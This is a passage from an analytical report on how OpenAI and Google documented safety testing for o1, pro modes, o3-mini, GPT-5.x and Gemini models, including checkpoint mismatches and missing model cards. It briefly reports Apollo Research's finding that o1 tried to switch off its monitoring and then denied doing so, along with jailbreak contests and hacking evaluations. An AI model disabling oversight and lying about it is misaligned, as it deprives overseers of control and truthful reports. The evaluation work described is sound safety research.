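An OpenAI spokesperson said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which the company published the next day. All governance decisions now went through the Safety Advisory Group, whose leader would change every year. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had led it for two months. Several teams now shared the work of testing for catastrophic risks and designing safeguards.

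Candela's move resembles Madry's in July 2024. Both times, the head of Preparedness moved to other work inside the company, OpenAI did not announce the move at the time, and the public explanation was that the company was bringing its safety work together. Each man held the post for less than a year. Of the five technical and security leaders OpenAI put on its new safety committee in May 2024, only two still had the same or similar jobs by April 2025. The other three, Madry, Schulman and Weng, had moved or left before R1.

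So the turnover of April 2025 continued an existing trend. It is harder to say whether the turnover affected the safety reports. Two days after Candela's announcement, OpenAI released o3 with a system card that included the Safety Advisory Group's conclusions, so the reorganization had not stopped the review of the company's most important model. But spreading safety work across teams could still make it less clear who must produce the report for a less prominent model.

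The reshuffling has continued. In February 2026, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment, which had inherited some of Brundage's projects. Heidecke and Achiam left that summer. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, which the company disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In a memo about Heidecke's departure, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that release cycles "have come down greatly" and that coordinating safety work was harder than ever.

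## The o1 system card: risk tests run on an earlier version

OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024 and published its system card the same day, a big improvement on the 87-day wait for GPT-4o's card. But OpenAI had run the catastrophic-risk tests on an earlier version of o1, and took two weeks to explain clearly which results this affected.

The release began a campaign in which OpenAI announced something every working day from 5 to 20 December, according to TechRepublic. That schedule probably left little room to delay the release. The campaign ended with the announcement of o3, a month before R1 came out.

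o1's ratings in the card matched those of o1-preview, the version OpenAI had released in September. The Safety Advisory Group rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy, so its overall rating was medium, the limit for release.

### What the original card disclosed

The original card, a PDF of more than 40 pages, has no section on which version OpenAI tested, and the information is scattered. On page 2, OpenAI warns that exact scores for the public version "may vary slightly" because of system updates, final parameters and other factors. On page 13, it briefly mentions that METR tested "an earlier checkpoint of o1". The most important sentence is on page 15, shortly before the catastrophic-risk results, where OpenAI describes the o1 in those tests as "a near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning a late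 version that already had its safety training.

OpenAI disclosed the mismatch in a sentence on page 15, where few readers would notice it. In its charts and tables, the company labels the tested model simply "o1". Even a reader who found and understood the sentence could not tell how the near-final version differed from the final one, or whether the other half of the card, on refusals and jailbreaks, had the same problem.

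### The section added on 19 December

Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI added a short "Scope of testing" section to the web version of the card and dated the addition in a footnote. The section lists which tests used each of two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release.

OpenAI used the released version to test whether o1 refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals), makes things up or shows bias. It also lists the released version for its multilingual tests and its checks on the chain of thought, the written reasoning o1 produces before it answers. It used the near-final version for outside red-teaming and all testing under the Preparedness Framework. The results that determined whether OpenAI could release o1 therefore came from a different version than the one people could use.

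This list isn't entirely reliable. Further down the same page, OpenAI describes its main chain-of-thought test, in which a monitor built on GPT-4o searched about 100,000 responses for signs of deception and flagged 0.17%. Those responses came from o1-preview, but OpenAI then attributes them to o1. OpenAI also lists red-teaming under the near-final checkpoint, but says that red-teamers worked on "various snapshots" of o1 between October and early December.

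OpenAI launched a third, improved version of o1 on 17 December, and another footnote clarifies that the card's results are only for the two earlier checkpoints. Within two weeks of its publication, the card was out of date for developers, who got the new version first. OpenAI planned to move ChatGPT to that version soon afterwards.

OpenAI also made some changes without marking them. On the amended page, it credits part of o1's resistance to misuse to deliberative alignment, a method of training a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. This method does not appear in the original's introduction or list of safeguards. One reference on the amended page has an access date of 21 December, two days after the dated addition, but the date of the last update at the top of the page is still 5 December. These are small matters, but they make it harder to establish what OpenAI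 had told the public on a given day.

Even so, the new section gave readers most of the information they needed in a few lines, which OpenAI could have written on 5 December.

### The hacking and coding scores

The cybersecurity results best illustrate why the version matters. OpenAI gave o1 more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model passed a challenge if any of its twelve attempts succeeded, and each attempt allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use.

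| Level of challenge | o1 (near-final) | o1-preview | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 46% | 50% | 61% |
| College | 13% | 25% | 21% |
| Professional | 13% | 16% | 21% |

The tested version of o1 solved about half as many college-level hacking challenges as o1-preview, an odd result for a new flagship. In the card, OpenAI attributes the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. But according to the section added on 19 December, the changes OpenAI made between the near-final checkpoint and the release included better instruction following and better format following (producing output in the form that a program expects). OpenAI had thus measured o1's hacking ability while the model had a weakness that the company reduced before release. The released o1 was very likely better at hacking, but the amended card has no new scores to show by how much.

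The low rating for cybersecurity was probably correct anyway. o1-preview had scored higher than the near-final o1 and still received a low rating. So did o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model from January 2025. The last column of the table shows o3-mini's scores on a slightly revised set of challenges, taken from its system card (OpenAI, 2025). The released o1 would have needed to do much better than both models to be rated medium.

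The low rating for autonomy looks less reliable. One of the main tests behind it was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for the model to fix. The near-final o1 solved 40.9% of them, about the same as o1-preview's 41.3%. When OpenAI launched the improved o1 on 17 December, it reported a score of 48.9% and again gave 41.3% for o1-preview, so the set-up was probably the same. *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (OpenAI, 2024) described the new version as "maintaining the frontier capabilities we evaluated in our o1 System Card", although its score was eight points higher than the near-final version's. It is unclear how much of that gain was already in the version of 5 December.

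Six weeks later, o3-mini became the first OpenAI model rated medium for autonomy, which OpenAI attributed mainly to its performance on this test. o3-mini scored 61% with a tool that OpenAI had built for editing and debugging files. With the simpler public software that OpenAI used for its other models, the launch version of o3-mini scored 39% and o1 scored 48%. OpenAI reported no score for o1 with its own tool, so the two models can be compared only on the public software, where o1 did better despite its lower risk rating.

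The released version of o1 quite possibly deserved a medium rating for autonomy too. That rating would not have stopped the release. But the ratings are meant to help OpenAI notice when a model has moved closer to the limit, and in this case the company may not have noticed until the next model.

### OpenAI's argument that the results still applied

OpenAI's defense is that the changes were small. The base model (the model after the first and main phase of training) stayed the same, and the company describes the differences as "incremental post-training improvements". It "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable".

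This is convincing for some of the tests. Most of a model's information about viruses or reactors comes from its base model, and better formatting doesn't add to it. The biology results were also some way below the limit. Experts from Signature Science, a company specializing in national security, tried to use o1 to design new chemical and biological weapons. They rated 22 of their 34 scenarios medium risk, 12 low and none high. They used a version without refusal training, so refusals did not lower the ratings. The Safety Advisory Group then gave the version with safeguards the same ratings as the version without them, to be cautious.

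The argument is weaker for long tasks with tools, such as hacking and coding. A badly formatted command fails no matter how much the model knows, so a modest improvement in formatting can greatly improve results. An unchanged base model is also less reassuring for o1 than for an older kind of model, because OpenAI taught o1 to reason after the base model was finished. It did this through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for good answers.

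OpenAI also offers no evidence for its conclusion, such as results from a test in which both checkpoints attempted the same tasks. Studies with human experts take a long time (in one, six biologists spent a week with o1), so it would be unreasonable to expect OpenAI to repeat them after every small change. But the hacking and coding tests are largely automatic. Rerunning them on the released version would mostly have taken computing power, and if OpenAI's argument is right, the new scores would have confirmed it.

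OpenAI had done something similar in September, when it ran persuasion tests on a near-final version of o1-preview. In a note in the December card, it explains that the o1-preview figures there come from the deployed version. OpenAI was therefore comparing the finished version of the old model with an unfinished version of the new one, which may partly explain why o1 looked no better than its predecessor.

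Testing an older version can also make a model look less safe than it is. Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking contests, let people attack the near-final o1, and about 6% of attempts to get harmful text succeeded, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4o. In a similar contest for the o3-mini card, attacks succeeded less often on o1 (1.9%) than on GPT-4o (4.0%). The two contests covered different topics and defined success differently, so the reversal is only weak evidence that the released o1 had better safeguards, though it does show that the first figure was a poor guide to the released model.

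### The public dispute

The argument began when people compared o1's scores with o1-preview's. The analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that o1 was worse in many ways on OpenAI's own benchmarks and asked what the company had done to it. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model or reduced its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that some of the benchmarks "were not run on the release version of o1" and added, "I am not entirely sure why we did not communicate this better".

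Zvi Mowshowitz had drafted a long review of the card, assuming that the results were for the released model. Some of the scores were so low that he had refused to believe them and blamed OpenAI's methods. After Roon's reply, he rewrote the review as *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, arguing that OpenAI had tested the wrong model and failed to tell readers. He also thought the tests did too little to bring out the abilities of the version they covered. He sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and asked which parts of the card applied to the full o1 and to o1 pro, its high-compute mode. Two days later he had received no substantive answer.

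OpenAI added its section on checkpoints the following week. The company does not say why, but the section answers most of Mowshowitz's question, so public criticism was probably part of the reason.

Roon's defense of the tests made the problem worse. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, Roon said that OpenAI now had to write more cards because progress was so rapid, and that the Preparedness tests were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to showcase their abilities. Testing a weaker version for a showcase would hurt only OpenAI, but when the purpose is to certify safety, a score that is too low is the error to worry about. Roon also assured people that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way", which confirmed that the tests had understated what the model could do.

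OpenAI warns in the card that its results are a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better prompting or further training could bring out more. Mowshowitz argued that deciding a model is safe requires an upper bound. Testing a weaker checkpoint pushes the lower bound down further, which makes it even less useful for that decision.

He also overstated his case. He claimed that there was no proper o1 system card "at all", apart from the outside red-teaming reports. He assumed that the refusal and jailbreak results came from an old checkpoint and hoped the real o1 would do better. OpenAI made clear on 19 December that these were the real o1's results. That makes some of them slightly more worrying, since o1 did a little worse than o1-preview on the harder refusal test (92% safe responses against 93.4%) and on jailbreaks written by people (94% against 96%).

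His other mistake was to presume that METR, unlike OpenAI, had tested the final o1. METR corrected him, saying it had tested neither the released o1 nor o1 pro, and this had been in the card from the start. The correction helps his broader argument, though, because the METR results he found "rather scary" came from a weaker model than the public got.

Finally, he exaggerated when he called the cybersecurity result "completely obsolete" and thought it gave readers no information. Tests of a near-final version with the same base model are decent evidence about the final one, if readers know that the versions differ and which way the difference probably changes the result.

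It would be harsh to blame Mowshowitz for the first mistake, because he wrote before the amendment, when readers could not tell from the original card which version the refusal tests had used. The episode shows fairly well why the missing section mattered, since a careful reader spent hours on the document and still got about half of it wrong. His guess that o1 might deserve a medium rating in another category has held up rather well, given the later coding scores.

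### What the outside testers had

None of the outside testers with results in the card appears to have had the released model. Apollo Research tested o1 for scheming, and OpenAI says this kind of outside testing used the near-final checkpoint. When Apollo gave o1 a goal that conflicted with its developers' wishes and told it to pursue that goal at all costs, o1 tried to switch off what it took to be its monitoring in 5% of cases. When questioned afterwards, it nearly always denied what it had done or gave a false explanation. Apollo thought o1 was not capable enough of acting on its own for this to lead to a catastrophe, but that sort of ability improves when a model gets better at following instructions and using tools.

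METR gave its checkpoint a set of long computer tasks. After METR adapted its software to the model, o1 did about as well as people limited to two hours per task. But METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, meaning they came from problems such as misusing the tools provided rather than from a lack of ability. It also had no information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training. METR later explained that its definition of "spurious" was broad, and that about half of such failures in earlier models had been easy to fix. Even so, a better version could still score much higher.

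The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested o1 before its release. OpenAI mentions their work in the system card but does not include the results or say which checkpoint they tested. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) call it an "early version" that lacked the full set of safeguards planned for the public release. They also describe the tested model as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024", which sounds like the final model. The date probably refers to o1 in general, not the exact checkpoint, because the institutes finished their first findings before the release and expected the public version to have more safeguards.

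The early version often made errors in calling tools and formatting its output. This was a more serious problem than the missing safeguards, which matter little in a test of what a model can do. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to tool use might do better on many of the tests.

Their results fit this warning. In the US institute's tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best other model, and was the only model to solve three challenges involving cryptography. On the UK institute's software engineering tasks, which required using tools over many steps, o1 succeeded 50% of the time, against 67% for the best other model. On general reasoning tasks it was almost level, at 57% against 58%. A model that reasons well but handles tools badly would produce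 roughly this pattern, although differences between the test sets could also explain some of it.

The UK figure for o1's success rate on "apprentice"-level hacking challenges is uncertain. The technical report gives 46%, the same as the best other model, but the summary that accompanied it, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives 36%. The institutes do not explain the difference.

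The two institutes published their summary on 18 December, one day after OpenAI launched the new o1 for developers. That version supported function calling, which lets a model use outside tools, and could keep its output to a format the developer chose. METR, the two institutes and OpenAI's own staff had all tested versions that were weak at tool use, formatting or following instructions, the same areas OpenAI improved in the new version. The institutes had been careful to make no claims about other versions of o1, which by then included every version the public could use.

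### The o3-mini card, eleven days after R1

OpenAI had tested near-final versions before o1, as its note about the September persuasion tests for o1-preview shows, so the practice was at least four months old when R1 came out. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini with a system card that was better in this respect than o1's.

| | o1, December 2024 | o3-mini, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and jailbreak tests by OpenAI | Released version | Released version |
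| Catastrophic-risk tests by OpenAI | Near-final version | Released version, except for two persuasion tests and one coding run |
| Outside red-teaming | Near-final or earlier versions | Near-final version |
| When OpenAI explained which version it had tested | Two weeks after launch | At launch |

The exceptions in the second row differ in importance. The two persuasion tests relied on human raters, so repeating them would have been slow. In the coding run, o3-mini scored 61% with OpenAI's own tool, and this result was central to the medium rating for autonomy. OpenAI says near the start of the card that everything apart from red-teaming and the persuasion tests used the final model. Only in the coding section does it say that this run used "a non-final checkpoint" that differed slightly from the launch candidate. OpenAI's summary of its testing was therefore wrong about the most consequential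 score in the card, which came from a version that was never released. The error is less worrying because the score raised the risk rating rather than lowering it.

The o3-mini card also describes less outside testing than o1's. Gray Swan is the only outside organization OpenAI lists for red-teaming, while the o1 card had also included work by METR and Apollo and mentioned the two government institutes. Some of the difference may be because o3-mini was a small, fast model and not a flagship. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, so it would have been easier for OpenAI to repeat its tests on the final checkpoint.

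OpenAI took more care over which version it tested for the o3-mini card than it had for o1, though any immediate effect of R1 on its testing should have appeared there first. This is only weak evidence against a sudden break in January, because OpenAI had prepared most of the release before R1 came out. It had invited safety researchers in December to apply for early access to its next frontier models, and Gray Swan's contest used a near-final o3-mini on 4 January. OpenAI could have skipped the final round of tests in the eleven days after R1 and evidently didn't, but those tests may already have been under way.

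R1 is also unlikely to have caused the improvement. The section on versions in the o3-mini card has the same title and nearly the same wording as the one OpenAI added to the o1 card on 19 December. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI applied what it had learned from criticism of the o1 card to its next model. This suggests that public complaints could still improve OpenAI's documentation at the end of 2024, at least when the fix took little work.

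The improvement did not extend to METR, which received an earlier checkpoint when it tested GPT-4.5 in February, as it had with o1 in December. The practice therefore began before R1 and continued after it. A race with DeepSeek is not needed to explain the GPT-4.5 lapse.

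## o1 pro: a stronger setting with no safety results of its own

On 5 December 2024, OpenAI released the full o1 along with a stronger version called o1 pro mode, which was sold through ChatGPT Pro, a new $200-a-month subscription. The o1 system card has no results for pro mode, so OpenAI launched its most powerful product of the year without publishing any safety tests of it. It has since sold "pro" versions of many of its reasoning models, usually with few or no safety results of their own.

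### More computation for each answer

OpenAI described o1 pro mode as a version of o1 that "uses more compute to think harder". Answers took so long that ChatGPT displayed a progress bar. OpenAI did not explain how the mode worked. It has said that later pro versions use parallel test-time compute, which means that the model works through several lines of reasoning at once while answering. Outsiders generally assume that the system then picks the best attempt.

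OpenAI compared o1 pro with o1 in mathematics, programming and science. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 78% of the problems and o1 pro 86%, according to *Higher Reasoning*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI also applied a stricter rule, counting a question as solved only if the model answered it correctly in all four attempts. By that rule, o1 scored 67% and o1 pro 80%. The gap grew from 8 points to 13, which fits OpenAI's claim that the main strength of pro mode was reliability.

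o1 pro also did better than o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, biology and chemistry. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI six weeks earlier, put its score at 79% in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *o1 Turns Pro*.

These gains are modest, but greater reliability matters more in a long task, where one failed step can ruin the rest. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time will finish the whole task about 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time.

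### What the o1 card covers

OpenAI says in the introduction that the card covers o1 and o1-mini, a smaller model. The list of tested versions that OpenAI added on 19 December does not mention pro mode either. The closest OpenAI comes to addressing it is saying that the evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models", which a generous reader could take to include o1 pro. OpenAI did not explain why o1's results should hold for a stronger setting.

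OpenAI had external experts test how useful o1 pro was, and said in the launch announcement that they found its answers more reliably accurate and comprehensive, especially in data science, programming and case law analysis. If anyone ran safety tests on it, OpenAI didn't publish the results.

The lack of separate safety results for o1 pro is hard to call a broken promise, because the White House commitments cover new models, and a new setting for an existing model arguably isn't a new model.

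### Does a stronger setting need its own tests?

The case for relying on o1's card is that o1 pro was the same model. The extra computation did not change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so o1 pro probably refused much the same requests as o1. Outsiders could also build a rough version of pro mode by asking o1 the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. A company should therefore release a model only if it would be safe even when a malicious user adds software of this kind. If o1 met that standard, OpenAI's pro mode added no new danger.

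This is a decent argument, but it works only if OpenAI's tests showed what o1 could do at its strongest. Some of them came fairly close. In the hacking tests, OpenAI counted a task as solved if o1 succeeded once in twelve attempts, which may credit o1 with more ability than pro mode has. But that scoring makes sense only when an attacker can tell which attempt worked. A hacker knows immediately on finding the hidden text, but someone with twelve different laboratory protocols doesn't know which one is right, so a system that reliably picks it would be a real help.

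OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeats the company's warning that test results are only a lower bound on a model's ability. It lists "longer rollouts" (more steps of work by the model) and "different forms of scaffolding" (software built around the model) among the things that could bring out more ability. A pro mode is probably some combination of the two. OpenAI cannot easily argue that a test without these additions is enough to judge a product that has them.

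There is also good evidence that extra computation can raise ability a lot. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, published in September 2024, reports o1's scores on AIME with different amounts of computation. The model averaged 74% with one attempt at each problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a trained scoring system to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. *Higher Reasoning* also describes research at Google in which a model with well-chosen extra computation outperformed one 14 times larger on problems the smaller model already had some chance of solving, and no company would release a model that much larger on the basis of the smaller one's safety tests.

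Hacking, unlike mathematics, is a dangerous ability, and it shows the same pattern. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, up to 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt on narrow hacking tasks and up to 100 million on simulated company networks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's results were still improving as it approached those limits.

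The two sides are mostly discussing different kinds of tests. Results on refusals and bias should carry over to a pro version fairly well, since they depend on how OpenAI trained the model. Results on dangerous abilities may not, because they depend on how much the system can do with that training. The dangerous-ability results matter most when the standard model is already close to a limit in OpenAI's safety framework.

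The practical risk from o1 pro was probably small, because o1's biology results were some way below the limit for release. The low rating for autonomy was less certain, and o1 pro was even more likely than o1 to deserve a medium rating. A few automated coding tests would have helped to settle this.

### o1-pro for developers, o3-pro and GPT-5 pro

OpenAI made o1-pro available to developers in March 2025, two months after R1, without a new system card. Developer access somewhat strengthened the case for testing the model, because a developer could build it into a program that sent it thousands of requests, while a subscriber had to type questions into ChatGPT.

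| Pro version | Released | Safety results that OpenAI published for it |
|---|---|---|
| o1 pro | December 2024 | None |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | None; OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card |
| GPT-5 pro | August 2025 | Biology tests |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None that outside critics could find |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Some biology and hacking tests |

With o3-pro, OpenAI at least gave a reason, saying that it used the same underlying model as o3 and that full safety details were in the o3 card. Brundage replied that the point of calling the document a system card is that "the model isn't the only thing that matters". If OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, he wrote, "they should just say that". Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's test results on the same charts as o3's, since they were presumably different.

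Brundage wanted OpenAI to be open about what it had and hadn't done, but he wasn't demanding that it repeat every test. OpenAI's sentence about the o3 card left unclear what the company had done, because it would have been true whether or not o3-pro had been tested.

Two months later OpenAI did roughly what he had asked. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that GPT-5 pro is OpenAI's reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, with parallel test-time compute. It calls the standard model's safety results "strong proxies" and says that OpenAI did not rerun those tests for the pro version.

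OpenAI made an exception for biology and tested GPT-5 pro separately, because the standard model was already near the framework's "High" threshold and parallel computation can raise some scores further. A model reaches that threshold when it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. By testing pro separately, OpenAI conceded the critics' main point, at least for abilities close to a threshold. The compromise is sensible because it concentrates testing where the results could matter.

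Separate tests of the pro setting could not have changed much in this case, because OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5 Thinking as High in biology and chemistry with or without that setting, and to apply the matching safeguards. The tests were still useful to outsiders, who could compare the two versions on the same charts.

### The complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. It published scores for Pro on several tests of general ability, but the introduction to the system card names only the Thinking version. Two outside researchers then argued in an online post that Pro was probably the world's best model for several risky kinds of work, including biological research, and that OpenAI had released it without publishing any safety test results.

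They had come across the issue by accident. While preparing an evaluation of another model, they meant to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on a set of biology research questions but ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead, at a cost of $6,000. Pro scored noticeably higher. They looked for official results to compare with theirs and found none. They estimated that for about two months, GPT-5.2 Pro had been the strongest model available for at least some dual-use biology tasks (those useful for both medicine and weapons).

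After readers pointed out that the post had missed some history, the researchers corrected it. They had presented the missing safety results as a recent development, but acknowledged that the practice of omitting them went back at least to o3-pro and that others had already criticized it. They also accepted that a pro version was probably the Thinking model with extra computation, not a separate model. They had not known about OpenAI's "strong proxies" explanation for GPT-5.

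Even the corrected date is six months too late, because OpenAI had already done the same with o1 pro. The two researchers who made the original mistake follow these releases closely. They saw that a report was missing, reasonably assumed that this was a new lapse, and learned only later how long the practice had been going on.

The researchers still recommended that a small independent team quickly test each new top model after its release. If the aim is to reduce immediate danger, this seems to me only partly right. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI runs filters around its models that would apply to Pro too.

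The stronger reason to publish results is that they show governments and researchers how fast dangerous abilities are growing. A system card for the weaker version understates that growth.

### GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra

Seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. It again called the standard model's results strong proxies for Pro's, but said it had tested Pro separately where the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks". The text of the card includes some of the Pro scores, so readers can see how good a proxy the standard model was.

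It was not especially good at biochemistry. GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. The pro setting added about 7 points to GPT-5.5's score, roughly five times the gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. These gains were still well below the 30-point jump that OpenAI had decided in advance would call for further investigation.

Another test covered tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. The test has only 60 questions, so Pro beat the baseline by one question, and OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology. Still, the result shows that a pro version can exceed a baseline that the model tested in its place does not reach.

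OpenAI was more selective in testing Pro's hacking ability. It ran Pro on a test of attacks on web applications, where both versions did slightly better than earlier models. It skipped Pro on the capture-the-flag challenges because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of that scale, which is a fair reason. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.5 large amounts of computation to attack real, well-protected software, to check that it was below "Critical", the framework's highest level.

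The company went further with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts gave the model a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra ran at a setting called Ultra, with up to 64 subagents (helper copies that work in parallel). It took 29 hours to break into a version of a browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. These tests come close to what the critics of o1 pro and o3-pro wanted, because they measure a powerful system and not just the model inside it.

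Pro versions still exist, though. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that paying customers would get one for Astra. In the biology section of the card, OpenAI discusses scores for Astra and for a version without refusals, but none for Astra Pro. OpenAI therefore seems to test high-compute settings where it thinks the risk is greatest, with no fixed rule that every pro version gets its own results.

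### What the habit shows about R1

R1 came out 46 days after o1 pro, so its release can't have caused OpenAI to leave pro mode out of the card. A preview of R1 was already public in December 2024, and *Higher Reasoning* mentions it among o1's rivals, but R1 didn't cause a shock until late January. OpenAI followed its own precedent when it released o3-pro without safety results in June 2025. If missing safety results are a sign of low standards, o1 pro suggests that standards were already low before R1 rather than collapsing after it.

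Once OpenAI had decided that a pro version could rely on another model's card, each new release mostly repeated that decision, so the five pro versions with thin documentation are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

We also can't tell from this precedent what OpenAI would have done without R1. After complaints about o1's checkpoints, the company corrected its card within two weeks, and it did better with o3-mini in January. In a calmer year, it might have fixed the gap for pro versions just as quickly instead of waiting until August. Nobody outside the company has evidence for this, but it remains possible even though the habit is older than R1.

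Competition alone is a poor explanation for the later record. OpenAI began to publish some results for pro versions in August 2025, when competition was at least as intense as in December 2024. By then, however, its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, which made the extra tests harder to skip. We can also infer little about GPT-4.1 from o1 pro, because GPT-4.1 was a new model, with no closely related model whose results could stand in for its own.

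## Google's Gemini reports from 1.5 to 2.5

Google also released leading models without safety reports before R1. In late 2024, it repeatedly opened new models to the public as "experimental" and published a card later or not at all, whereas OpenAI treated o1 pro as a setting that another model's card could cover. Sixteen days after R1 came out, Google declared Gemini 2.0 Flash a finished product but still published no card for more than two months.

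### The standard Google set with Gemini 1.5

Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, documented its early Gemini models at length. In *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first generation, Google says it writes an internal model card for every version that passes its safety review and releases external cards "on an ongoing basis", in updates to its technical reports and in documentation for business customers. If Google followed this procedure, it had an internal card for each later model by the time it approved the release, so the 2025 delays were mostly in publishing.

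Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024. In May, as Google was adding Gemini 1.5 Pro to its consumer and office products, its *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents* pointed readers to an updated technical report. The report included results from hacking tests and described a program in which a few independent groups look for weaknesses in Google's safety work. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the report on a later generation, refers back to that program and explains how it worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google paid the groups, let them choose their own methods, and gave them access to the model for "a number of weeks".

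Even so, Google did not publish a complete report when it launched Gemini 1.5. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) cites Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, who pointed out that Google published the model's dangerous-capability results in June 2024, about four months after announcing it. The gap was probably shorter for users, since a company can announce a model before most people can use it. Google's standard in 2024 was a detailed report that it kept adding to over several months, with outside testing and dangerous-capability results.

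### The experimental models of late 2024

From August 2024, Google often released new models first as "experimental". In a November 2024 help page for developers, Google explained that experimental models were "not for production use", that it could replace them without notice, and that they might never become stable products. Google wanted to gather feedback, get updates to developers quickly, and "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". The last aim is openly competitive, and Google stated it two months before R1.

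The page does not mention safety reports, so a developer reading it had no reason to think that "experimental" meant "no model card yet". The label did not restrict access either, because Google made the models available to all users.

Google's release log and its list of replaced models together show ten experimental releases between 1 August and 19 December 2024. The early ones were new versions of Gemini 1.5, which already had a report, so demanding a separate card for each would be excessive. The lack of cards is harder to excuse for the later ones. Willison (2024) reports in *Say hello to gemini-exp-1121* that two models from November each spent time at the top of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. These votes do not measure dangerous abilities, but they show that the "experimental" label already covered some of the strongest models available.

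A third model, gemini-exp-1206, was an early version of Gemini 2.0 Pro and, judging by its name, came out on 6 December. Google never published a card for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, notes only in a footnote that the model was released "as an experimental model only". The list also has no card for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Google's first response to OpenAI's o1, which it made available on 19 December.

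### Gemini 2.0 Flash, a finished product without a card

Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash as an experimental model on 11 December 2024, 40 days before R1. Developers could use it immediately, as could anyone with the Gemini app by selecting it from a menu. Hassabis (2024), the head of Google DeepMind, announced the model in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*. In a section on safety, he described work with an internal review committee and outside experts, as well as automated red-teaming. He gave no results and did not promise a card, whereas OpenAI had promised one when it launched GPT-4o.

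Hassabis also wrote that general availability "will follow in January", so Google had chosen the timing more than a month before DeepSeek released R1. Google gave an updated version to all users of the Gemini app around the end of January and made the model generally available to developers on 5 February, slightly later than planned. If R1 put pressure on Google to finish sooner, it had no visible effect on the date.

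According to Google's later explanation, it should have published a model card at general availability. Its announcement of 5 February instead included two short paragraphs on safety (Google, 2025). Google described a training method in which Gemini criticizes its own answers and automated attacks to find weaknesses, but again published no results.

In early April the technology site Techsoma reported that neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro had a model card. This was correct at the time, but Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) is dated 15 April.

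| Model | First public release | General availability | First card | Gap from first release | Gap from general availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 6 December 2024, experimental | Never | None | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024, experimental | 5 February 2025 | 15 April 2025 | 125 days | 69 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 5 February 2025, preview | 25 February 2025 | 10 April 2025 | 64 days | 44 days |
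| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, experimental | 17 June 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Card came 62 days earlier |

The date for Flash-Lite, a cheaper version of Flash, is slightly uncertain, because Google DeepMind's list does not separate first publication from later updates.

The card for Gemini 2.0 Flash is about six pages long and contains little about safety. Google reports five automated scores, each as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of its content rules fell by one percentage point for text, both in English and across languages, but rose by 1.5 points when the input included an image. Google calls this a small regression and says that the overall violation rate stayed low, but it does not give the rate. Google published these results after people had been using the model with images for four months.

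Google also says that before release it ran tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it gives no results from them.

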